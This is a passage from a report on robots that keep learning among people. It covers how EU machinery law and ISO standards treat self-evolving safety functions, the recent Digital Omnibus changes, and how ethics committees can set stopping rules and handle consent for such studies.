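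A control group whose robot has a fixed policy can separate the effect of the robot's learning from the effect of people getting used to it. Suppose complaints fall from 20% to 8% of sessions with a learning robot, and from 20% to 12% with a fixed one. Familiarity then accounts for eight percentage points of the improvement, and learning for the other four.

### Standards and law for a robot that keeps learning

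The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the workplace application in which a company uses it. It includes the contact and separation limits from ISO/TS 15066. A robot can stay within these limits however often its policy changes, as long as the part of the system that enforces them stays fixed. Companies may follow the standard voluntarily or because a law or contract requires it. The standard doesn't cover the museum greeter, which is not an industrial robot.

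The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has more specific rules for machines that change after delivery. It defines machinery broadly enough to include a greeter robot with motorised arms and wheels, although it exempts some products, such as certain household appliances. Under the dates set in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

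The strictest rules concern safety functions that learn. An outside body must assess whether products in six categories meet the requirements. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, these categories include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and machines with such systems built in.

A robot can therefore learn without falling into either category. Thumm and Althoff's arm learned where to move, but the shield that performed the safety function stayed fixed. Brorholt and colleagues' shield kept learning, and a product that relied on it to protect people would probably need outside assessment. A blocker that engineers train on human vetoes and then freeze before delivery is harder to classify, because the regulation's definitions don't include self-evolving behaviour.

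Annex III of the regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards from the ways the machine is designed to change, if they are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The annex also prohibits changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. It covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine as well as injury, so a robot could fail to comply even if it never touches anyone.

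An update turns a machine into a new product that needs a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". The European Union defines this as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Planned learning therefore belongs in the original risk assessment, which relies heavily on the manufacturer's foresight. If the greeter learned to approach people from behind, for example, the manufacturer might have planned the learning but not the result.

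The regulation exempts machinery built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. Many laboratory prototypes would qualify, but a commercial robot that learns in a cafeteria or shopping mall may not.

The rules changed again on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. This law amends the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Instead, the European Commission must add relevant health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The campaign group EDRi criticises the wider deal as a rollback of safeguards, and its *AI Omnibus deal* points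 out that the deal pushes AI in machinery towards sector-specific rules instead of rules common to all sectors. Whether people near learning robots lose protection depends on what the Commission adds.

Manufacturers also need harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet the law's requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until these are available, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science. Research on robots that learn among people includes few records of what went wrong. The Commission needs such records too, because it must consider known accidents and serious "close calls" when it decides which products need stricter assessment.

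### Ethics review

Universities and hospitals normally require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, to approve a study with people before it begins. The committee weighs the risks to participants against the value of the research and checks that participants can give informed consent and leave when they want to. For a laboratory prototype that product law does not cover, this review may be the main independent check.

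The committee has to approve a plan before anyone knows exactly what a learning robot will do, but it can still approve the list of actions, the physical limits and a rule for stopping the study. Suppose the researchers must stop if two of the first fifty visitors recoil. This rule would stop the study about 72% of the time if the robot makes 5% of visitors recoil, and about 9% of the time if it makes only 1% recoil. The researchers would have to record each recoil as it happens to apply the rule, and they could then publish the list of errors that most studies lack.

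Consent is harder to obtain in public than in a laboratory. A study participant can read about the robot and sign a form, but someone crossing an entrance hall may not know that a robot is learning from her. A notice at the door helps only if she sees it and can enter another way.

Committees also face a conflict over study size. Yu argues that learning from few samples is an ethical matter, because each sample is a physical interaction with a person. But fewer interactions provide weaker evidence of safety. A committee could ask researchers to begin with mild actions and a few well-informed adults, and to involve more vulnerable people only after enough incident-free interactions to meet a limit set in advance. But ethics review normally covers research, so a company whose product keeps learning in people's homes may never have to undergo it.
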